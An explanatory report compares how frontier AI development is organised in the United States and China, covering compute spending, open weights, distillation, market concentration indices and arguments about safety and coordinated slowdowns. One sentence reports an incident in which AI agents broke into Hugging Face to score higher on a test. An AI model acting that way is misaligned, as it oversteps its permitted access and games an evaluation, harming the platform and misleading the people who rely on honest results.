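# Few frontier labs or many: how the American and Chinese AI industries are built, and what follows for experimentation, openness and safety

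## Who builds frontier models in the United States and China

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models. Frontier models are general-purpose, so one model can write software, answer questions in science or law, and use other programs to carry out long tasks on its own. Most of the strongest come from the United States and China. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and all three sell access to their best models without releasing the models themselves. In China, a larger and more mixed group of companies builds models that come close, and most of these companies let anyone download their models. However, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, keeps its leading models closed, while Nvidia, the start-up Reflection and a few other American developers publish theirs.

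### What it takes to build one

A model is a network of simple processing units in many layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight, or parameter. The largest models now have trillions of weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model text, images and sound from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the model's output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces behaviour that scores well. For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring.

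The experts found that since early 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models were run, and less from making models bigger. Two Chinese models from autumn 2026 fit this pattern. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The phone maker Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same base as the previous version but put far more resources into reinforcement learning, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026).

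Building frontier models takes data, researchers and compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Compute costs the most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in stock-exchange filings that the Chinese start-up MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and development and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai, another Chinese start-up, spent $183 million on research and development compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, though that figure is based on press reports.

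The price of a single training run understates the total cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs behind released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for about 12% of Z.ai's yearly budget of $216 million and about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million. The margins of error are wide because Denain and Wu inferred the cost of most runs from assumed chip prices and efficiency, but exploration took most of the money at all three companies.

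Spending by American frontier labs has since grown sharply. Anthropic's costs for computing power and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is about as much as its total expenses for 2025.

### Weights, release and distillation

A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers or a partner's, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model puts the file online, so users can run the model on their own machines, adapt it to a special purpose and keep their data in-house. Chinese companies usually use the term "open source", but for AI models it mostly means open weights, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power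 the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The training data and code often stay private.

Size limits this openness in practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network (here about 104 billion parameters) to process each token, a word or piece of a word. This makes the model cheaper to run, but all 2.8 trillion parameters must still be available. Even at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, so in practice the full model is run by companies with servers full of AI chips. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they have published it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

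Closed weights do not keep a model's abilities entirely private either. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and every paying customer receives those outputs. Some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to produce a highly capable student, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Because the teacher must already have the ability, distillation helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

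Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. By its count, MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, and distillation is unlikely to fully explain how close the Chinese labs have come to American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats it as only one factor, because Chinese labs also publish technical reports with real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. Nvidia, in turn, has long relied on DeepSeek's models in the training recipes for its own Nemotron family, as Brand and Lambert point out.

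### The American field

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) sorts American developers into companies that began with AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and technology giants that took them up later, most notably Google but also Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Only three of the seven are in contention at the top: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from a range of benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Google was the next developer, with Gemini 4 Argon at 50.

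The companies trailing them are also well resourced. Epoch AI estimated that five American labs led the world in compute at the end of 2025: those three, Meta's lab and xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. xAI was probably fifth, yet it had carried out the largest publicly known training run, for its model Grok 4. Labs rarely publish such figures, so others may have run larger ones. Compute gets a company into this group but does not determine its rank. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, and less than a year later it led the index.

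Most American open-weight models either come from companies outside the top three or are scaled-down relatives of the models the top three sell. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS are in the second group. Meta's Llama was the standard choice for open weights until Alibaba's Qwen overtook it in popularity. Nvidia publishes most of Nemotron's training data along with the weights, which is unusual in any country. In October 2026 Reflection released Beam 1.0, which has 501 billion parameters. Brand and Lambert judged it the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model available.

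### The Chinese field

Chinese developers come from more varied backgrounds. The table covers the main ones.

| Group | Developer | Background | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology giants | Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Qwen |
| | ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | Doubao, Seed, Seedance (video) |
| | Tencent | WeChat, games | Hunyuan |
| | Baidu | Web search | Ernie |
| Start-ups | DeepSeek | Side project of a hedge fund | DeepSeek V and R series |
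| | Moonshot AI | Independent start-up | Kimi |
| | Z.ai (also Zhipu) | Spun out of Tsinghua University | GLM |
| | MiniMax | Independent start-up | M series, Hailuo (video) |
| | StepFun | Independent start-up | Step |
| Firms from other trades | Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat |
| | Xiaomi | Phones and household devices | MiMo |
| | Ant Group | Alipay payments | Ling |
| | China Telecom | Telephone networks | Xing |
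| Public laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Intern |

Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and Baichuan also maintain model families. Gul calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai "minor players". They are small companies compared with Alibaba or Tencent, but the description is misleading about their models, which were the leading open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's October ranking. In *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles*, Osawa recalled that China's push into AI had earlier been led by "six little dragons", which did not include DeepSeek: MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI.

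In China, companies from other industries also build language models, a pattern with no close American parallel. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, asked readers to imagine Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing language models from scratch. The Chinese counterparts are the games company miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. In mid-July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). OpenRouter's figures are a partial measure of use because they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

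Meituan's LongCat-2.0, from June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan says it trained the model entirely on Chinese processors. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) puts the cluster at 50,000 chips. Training a model this way is a notable feat under American export controls, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it is not yet the norm. Epoch AI reviewed more than 1,600 job postings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba and found that Chinese labs still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

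ByteDance is the largest exception to Chinese openness. It offers the models behind its Doubao chatbot only through its own apps and cloud service, though it publishes a separate series, Seed-OSS, with open weights. The public laboratories also release models, and some of their work serves the whole industry. For example, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops FlagOS, a free software layer that lets developers adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day.

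### DeepSeek's start in a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng, who studied in Zhejiang province, set up the investment firm High-Flyer in 2015, according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *Upstart Chinese AI company DeepSeek's founder started out*. High-Flyer was a quantitative fund, meaning that it traded on patterns its programs found in market data, and it used AI to predict trends. By 2021 it had grown to 100 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion. Unlike nearly all of China's other top quantitative funds, it had no one on its founding team with experience at American or European hedge funds, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023).

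In 2021 Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips for an AI side project, as Ma reported in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (2025). The timing was lucky, because the American controls came the following year. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer paid for everything, so DeepSeek could concentrate on basic research and publish its models without having to show outside investors a product. That arrangement has ended, and Peng reported in October in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026) that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing.

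### From 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI set the standard with ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese companies trailed for two years. That changed with two DeepSeek models, V3, released on 26 December 2024, and R1, released on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Investors had assumed that such models required American budgets, and after R1's release American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. By December 2025 DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning.

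Releases came faster in 2026. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 followed in June. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot published the weights and a technical report on 27 July. Four days later DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all announced new models or upgrades, according to Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026). In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which is about a fifth of K3's size. DeepSeek said it beat K3 on several tests, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026).

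Such comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark used. In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place with 55 points, 3 behind the leader. Artificial Analysis then introduced a new version of the index, on which the same model scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. The new version relies more on private questions and held-out answers, which developers cannot train on, so the old score may have overstated the model's ability. But Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of tasks, and it is impossible to tell from the total scores alone how much each change affected the result.

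In November all three American leaders had new models out: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Fable 5.2 took first place on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on a different benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. In China, Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and a new model from Baidu for the same month, and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro.

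China Telecom followed in early December with Xing4.1-Preview, which it trained on 8,192 Huawei chips, and MiniMax followed with its new flagship, M4. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power.

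## Three views of what the difference means

Observers broadly agree on who builds models in the two countries, but not on whether the difference helps or hurts. One view is that China's many developers are an advantage, because the country does not depend on any one company and its rivals cannot tell where the next strong model will come from. Another is that the United States has the advantage, because its few labs have the money and chips for the largest experiments and might be able to slow down together if AI became too dangerous. A third is that the number of Chinese developers is mostly a result of chip shortages, scarce capital, local subsidies and state policy. On this view, the same conditions also produced China's habit of releasing model weights, and both patterns may fade when the conditions change.

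### Breadth as a strength

Gul thinks it may be wrong to judge China by how many weeks or months its best model is behind the best American one, as most commentary does. Perhaps no Chinese company will ever beat OpenAI or Anthropic on every measure, but different companies could each beat them on one. ByteDance has come close in video. Its generator Seedance drew attention early in 2026 with a realistic clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting, and ByteDance paused the worldwide launch after major studios threatened legal action. If other companies did as well in coding, price or efficiency, China could match the United States overall without having a company equivalent to OpenAI.

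Gul also argues that a country with many capable developers has "no single point of failure", since others would still be at the frontier if one or two Chinese companies did badly. How much this helps depends on whether companies fail for separate reasons. If each lab independently had a 30% chance of dropping out of contention in a given year, the chance of all dropping out would be 2.7% (0.3³) for three labs and less than one in 100,000 for ten. Three labs therefore already give the United States most of the available protection against bad management or a failed training run. Ten labs are not much safer than three against a shock that hits every lab at once, such as tighter chip controls. Having more labs helps most with problems that affect only some of them, such as a wrong bet on a technique.

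Rivals also find it harder to predict what will come next. A foreign analyst who followed only the famous labs would have missed Meituan, whose LongCat-2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter in the month of its release. Gul notes that even experienced China watchers are often surprised. But the advantage may not last long, because a company that publishes its weights and a technical report shows competitors much of what it did.

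According to Gul, Chinese companies compete as hard with each other as with foreign ones. Many have gone in different directions, although such competition could push them all towards the same product. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* studied more than 6,000 entries in China's model registry, where companies file public-facing generative AI services with regulators before launch. It found that only a minority of leading developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, focused on large general-purpose text models. Alibaba gave priority to online retail and Tencent to entertainment, while MiniMax was working with a robotics company on robots that can hold a conversation. The filings show which services companies offer, so they are better evidence of commercial variety than of different approaches to training.

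Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to the case for breadth. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated the performance gap between the two countries at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks on their own, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed. Robert Lea, one of the analysts, took Kimi as a sign that Z.ai's success "was not a one-off". Successes by two companies in quick succession are better evidence of breadth than a success by one, but the size of the gap depends on the test. On Artificial Analysis's revised index that autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about a fifth below the leader.

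Open weights widen the field further, because outsiders can improve a model after its release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares official open-weight models with versions that other developers fine-tuned, meaning trained further for particular tasks. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The gains shrank as models grew, so they are smallest at the frontier. Some of the gains may be luck, since the top scorer among many variants tends to look better than it is.

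*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument about national strategies. It warns that the United States has come to depend on a single strategy of high-end chips, huge data centres and ever larger models. If that strategy disappoints, American labs and their investors will suffer together, and the wider economy might too. CSIS calculates that without information processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

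### Concentration as a strength

The costs of frontier models favour large producers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides them into the costs of pre-training a model, adapting it to particular uses and running it for customers. A lab pays for pre-training once, however many customers it has, so its average cost per customer falls as it gains customers. A lab that spends $1 billion on pre-training and has 10 million customers must recover $100 from each of them on top of running costs. A lab that spends the same amount and has 100 million customers must recover only $10 from each, so it can charge less than the smaller lab or spend the difference on a better model.

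Economists call this an economy of scale. Korinek and Vipra add an economy of scope, which comes from serving several markets with one product. The same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so a single lab can serve all three markets after paying for pre-training once, while three specialised labs would each have to pay for their own.

These fixed costs have risen fast. Spending on compute for leading models grew roughly threefold a year over about 15 years, even though chips became cheaper. A market can support only as many labs as its revenue beyond running costs can pay for. If that is $30 billion a year, it can fund ten labs that each spend $3 billion on new models, but only three that each spend $9 billion. Korinek and Vipra therefore see a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market also grows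 as models improve, and they considered it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Once a lab is ahead, it gains other advantages. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a new company has to pay them a premium to move. A lab with better models can also use them to write code for the next generation. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. If the loop is strong enough, the leading lab's lead keeps growing.

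They were describing a tendency, and the market has already moved against it once. In 2023 they saw OpenAI far ahead with GPT-4, but by November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The American frontier has since narrowed to three companies, which is consistent with their theory. But China gained strong developers over the same period, which rising costs alone cannot explain.

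The labs apply similar reasoning to research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that better algorithms cannot replace compute, because finding them takes compute. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements, and each improvement makes its chips more productive. The cycle speeds up as AI models take over more of the research. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. The paper cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

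Companies already differ widely in how much they spend on compute. In one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A lab with less compute can make up some of the difference by using its chips more efficiently.

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the American advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that China lacks both the chips and the "centralized talent" to rival the best American developers. It also argues that without distillation the American lead might be far longer than seven months. Its evidence is that Chinese models regularly follow American ones after a few months. Labs that learned from published research would lag by about as much, so the timing cannot show how much distillation contributed.

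Anthropic has a commercial interest in its argument, since the policies it wants would weaken its competitors. The argument is also about a country's total compute, which could be spread over many labs. It favours a few labs only if researchers can learn things from very large experiments that they cannot learn from many smaller ones.

Concentration might also make AI safer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the same study, warned that developers in close competition may neglect safety research and rush out dangerous capabilities. Regulators can also watch a few companies more easily than many, and a company with large profits can afford safety researchers whose work brings in no customers. Vipra and Korinek even preferred a monopoly by a responsible developer to a breakneck race, because the monopoly would give society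 time to understand and regulate the technology.

They also warned that profits could pay for faster development of more powerful and riskier models as well as for safety teams, and that a few rich companies can gain too much influence over their regulators. They recommended keeping the market open to newcomers and holding existing companies to high safety standards, much like public utilities. Anthropic makes a similar argument about countries. If Chinese labs were level with American ones or close behind, it argues, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

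A small group should also find it easier to agree on a slowdown. With three labs, only three pairs have to trust each other, compared with 190 pairs among twenty labs. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and is a leading advocate of fast development, also said the industry might have to pace itself. He had been shaken by an incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to score higher on a test.

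Even so, the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, without agreeing to slow down themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each player gains by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Two players are enough to create this dilemma, so having few labs does not remove it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September AI leaders were still urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, because they did not think they could safely slow the race on their own. A pact among American labs would also leave the Chinese ones free to continue.

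### The number of firms as a symptom

Brookings traces China's approach partly to necessity. American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in compute, so they work on efficiency. They give models away to attract users and then sell integration and support. Beijing has added to the chip shortage itself. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, China limited imports to favour its domestic chip industry. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

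Weak demand for paid software may matter as much as chips. Jenny Xiao, a partner at the venture capital firm Leonis Capital, said that Chinese labs had "no other choice" but to be open because neither consumers nor companies in China pay for software, Egypt Independent reported.

It is less obvious why scarcity should produce many developers, because by Korinek and Vipra's reasoning a country with little capital should have fewer. But in their 2023 study they also expected intense competition just behind the handful of companies making the most advanced models, where training costs less and more engineers have the skills. A follower can also learn from published research and distil a leader's outputs. If most Chinese labs are followers in this sense, China has many developers partly because it is behind, and some would drop out if they had to pay to develop frontier models themselves.

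Local governments add to the number of models. Qian found that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) for each model they file with regulators. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan (about $7 million) for foundation models above a certain training size. Many local governments cite the number of models as a sign of innovation. Qian suspects that some filings are only "geographic arbitrage", in which companies go where the rewards are highest, and warns against treating the total as a measure of progress.

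Filing rewards can easily matter to a small developer. Even MiniMax reported spending only about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, less than the highest reward per filing. But that figure covers training a single model, and Z.ai's research and development compute for half a year cost more than 250 times the highest reward. The rewards may explain why China has so many models from small developers, but they cannot explain the leading labs.

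China has subsidised other industries in a similar way. According to CSIS, the state often supports a whole sector instead of chosen companies, and 80% of the competition for that support is local. This encourages competition and reduces profits. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. Support is also unpredictable. About a third of industries receive it for only one year and about a quarter for more than a decade. AI developers could therefore face a shake-out if local governments lost interest. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke gives subsidies less weight and attributes the low earnings of Chinese AI companies mainly to fierce competition, which has turned models into a commodity.

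National policy, including American policy, may be another cause. Jin and colleagues reason that companies gain more from models they can run and change themselves when access to foreign chips and services becomes uncertain. To test this, they counted forks of language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A fork is a copy that a developer makes of a project in order to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The Chinese increase is about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into compression and other ways to save compute.

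Jin and colleagues present this as an association and do not claim it is causal. Other events could have had similar results. ChatGPT, for example, came out less than two months after the October 2022 controls and changed what developers everywhere worked on. Chinese policy had also encouraged open collaboration since 2015. Forks measure what software developers use and modify, so they are weak evidence about why a lab publishes its best model, and even weaker evidence about why China has so many labs.

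If particular conditions produced the Chinese pattern, it could end when they change. In spring 2026 Alibaba offered two new Qwen models only through its cloud service, and Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this to a lack of money, since Chinese labs had far less funding than American ones and the state had done little to support open models. But Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and China's president, Xi Jinping, called for open-source development at a conference in Shanghai.

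Xi's position might change if a Chinese lab built a model as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers three responses: leaving the labs alone, restricting access as Anthropic did, or nationalising the labs. Either of the last two would end open release at the frontier. Tencent and Baidu already keep their flagship models closed, so China could become much less open and still have many labs.

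### Where the views overlap

Chip shortages may have helped to create China's many open and efficient developers, and having so many may still make the country harder to hold back. Jin and colleagues accept both points. They call the ecosystem that grew up under American controls more distributed and potentially more resilient, which is close to Gul's position. Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, similarly wrote in Asia Times that export controls slowed China at the frontier but also pushed it towards its own chip suppliers. Those suppliers had about 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, a market in which Nvidia had once held 90% or more.

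Korinek and Vipra explain why there are few frontier labs, but they do not welcome the concentration. They warn that if AI could eventually do most work, the companies that controlled it would gain unprecedented economic, political and social power. They suggest data sharing, published research and open models as ways to keep the market competitive, at least until models become too dangerous to release. In 2023 they also worried that if businesses everywhere relied on the same model, an error in it would spread to all of them, and its owner could cut off any customer at will. Gul makes the same point about single failures, but applies it to the country that builds AI instead of its users.

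Anthropic acknowledges that Chinese labs have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, and that they are innovating, but argues that their innovations have not made up for the shortage of compute. It also agrees with ChinaTalk that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open release, which supports the idea that openness was a response to circumstances.

The other side makes concessions as well. Gul grants that the frontier is largely a contest among three American companies. Brookings expects Chinese developers to stay behind in compute for the foreseeable future. Yang doubts that distillation and clever engineering alone can produce the next major advance, though he also thinks the United States invests too little in open weights, energy and university computing.

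Part of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring a decisive advantage, and the Chinese one as a bet on wide adoption. Someone who cares most about the single best model has reason to prefer a few rich labs, while someone who cares how many factories and hospitals use AI may prefer many cheap suppliers, even if none of them leads.

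### The questions in dispute

The rest of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- How real is the contrast? Gul's argument needs many Chinese companies that can each build a competitive model. If subsidies inflate the count, or if a few companies build nearly all the strong models, the two countries are more alike than they seem.
- What do money and universities contribute? A shortage of capital could keep labs small and numerous, or it could force them to merge. A rich parent company may protect a lab from that pressure. Universities may supply enough people and ideas to make small labs viable, or they may mainly train staff for the large ones.
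- Does breadth speed up experiments? Many labs can try more ideas at once, but they may also repeat each other's failures. A few labs can run larger experiments, but they may all bet on the same approach.
- Why do Chinese labs release their weights? They may want users, lack paying customers, follow state policy or be responding to chip controls. If they publish mainly because they are behind, they may stop once they catch up.
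- Which structure is safer? A few labs are easier to monitor and have fewer parties to bring to an agreement, but they may race each other anyway and gain great power. Many labs spread that power more widely, but more of them have to behave responsibly, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous.

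## How concentrated model development is in each country

China has more AI developers than the United States, but the number of developers does not show how many have a significant share of the market. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. A market with only one firm scores 10,000 (100²), while a market split among a great many small firms scores close to 0.

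Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. Suppose three firms each have 30% of a market and ten others each have 1%. The large firms contribute 900 points each and the small ones 1 point each, so the index is 2,710. Ten equal firms would score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 3.7 for the 13-firm market. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which corresponds to fewer than about five and a half equal firms.

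The index also depends on which quantity the shares measure. A lab can release many of a year's models but earn very little of the revenue, or the reverse.

### The worldwide figures

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models. Developers worldwide scored about 490 in 2025 when measured by models released, which is equivalent to 20 developers of equal size. They scored 1,149 when measured by traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace on 20 July 2026, equivalent to about nine developers of equal size. The largest developer had 19% of that traffic, and each of the others had less than 16%.

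Concentration is much higher when the same developers are grouped by country. The country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to fewer than two countries with equal shares. But the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, equivalent to about two and a half countries with equal shares.

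Akimitsu mainly argues that models are the least concentrated part of the supply chain. One company, TSMC, does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory in AI chips, which gives a concentration index of 8,100. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A failure at either supplier would affect many labs at once, so having many labs would give little protection.

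None of these figures shows whether the American or the Chinese industry is more concentrated. A worldwide index mixes the two countries' own indices in the following way:

World index = (American share)² × American index + (Chinese share)² × Chinese index + a small remainder from other countries

With the 2025 shares, the world index is about 0.17 times the American index plus about 0.23 times the Chinese one, plus a remainder. If the remainder is close to zero, a world index of 490 is equally consistent with an American index of 2,000 and a Chinese one of about 630, or an American index of 500 and a Chinese one of about 1,740.

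### Concentration within each country

Measuring concentration in each country separately requires counts for each developer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts the notable models released by 20 organisations in 2025. In the United States, OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. Meta and the University of Illinois released 3 each, Nvidia 2 and the Allen Institute for AI 1. In mainland China, Alibaba released 11, and DeepSeek and Tsinghua University 4 each. ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai released 3 each, MiniMax 2, and Ant Group, Baidu and a research institute in Shenzhen 1 each.

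These counts give an index of about 2,230 for the United States and 1,720 for China, equivalent to 4.5 and 5.8 developers of equal size. China is less concentrated on this measure, but only by about one developer. Without universities and non-profit institutes, the indices rise to about 2,570 and 2,170, both above the 1,800 mark, and the difference shrinks to less than one company (3.9 against 4.6).

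Alibaba is the main reason the Chinese index is so high, since it released a third of the Chinese models. Five more notable models from Alibaba would have brought the Chinese index level with the American one. With so few models in the sample, one company releasing many models in a year can change the comparison.

The counts also credit a joint model to every partner, so the American entries add up to 52 although Stanford HAI counted only 50 American models, and the Chinese entries add up to 33 instead of 30. They give a modest update the same weight as a breakthrough, and they partly reflect how often a company releases models. OpenAI released almost three times as many notable models as Anthropic in 2025, yet Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in the autumn of 2026.

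### Why the model counts disagree

Akimitsu's sample has 79 Chinese models and 68 American ones, while Stanford HAI's has 30 and 50. Both use Epoch AI data for the same year, but the counts differ because Epoch AI keeps several lists with different entry requirements.

Akimitsu calls the 164 models "frontier models", but Epoch AI uses that label only for models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. It is unlikely that 164 models met that definition in one year. Akimitsu more likely used Epoch AI's list of large-scale models. A student project, *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, reports about 491 models on that list, close to Akimitsu's total of 506 for 2022 to 2026.

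A large-scale model is one whose training took more than 10²³ calculations. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), such training costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which is very little for a leading lab. The threshold is fixed, so more developers can afford to cross it as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI made a special effort to search Chinese sources for the list of these models.

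According to its documentation, Epoch AI includes a model on its list of notable models if it has state-of-the-art performance, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical importance or a high training cost. The cost must exceed $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. This criterion favours American labs, which have larger budgets. Epoch AI's staff can also add models they consider equally important, so the list depends partly on their judgement.

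The United States had about seven models on the stricter list of notable models for every ten on the large-scale list, while China had about four. These are not exact pass rates, because the lists only partly overlap. In 2025, China had more organisations training fairly large models, but the United States had more notable models.

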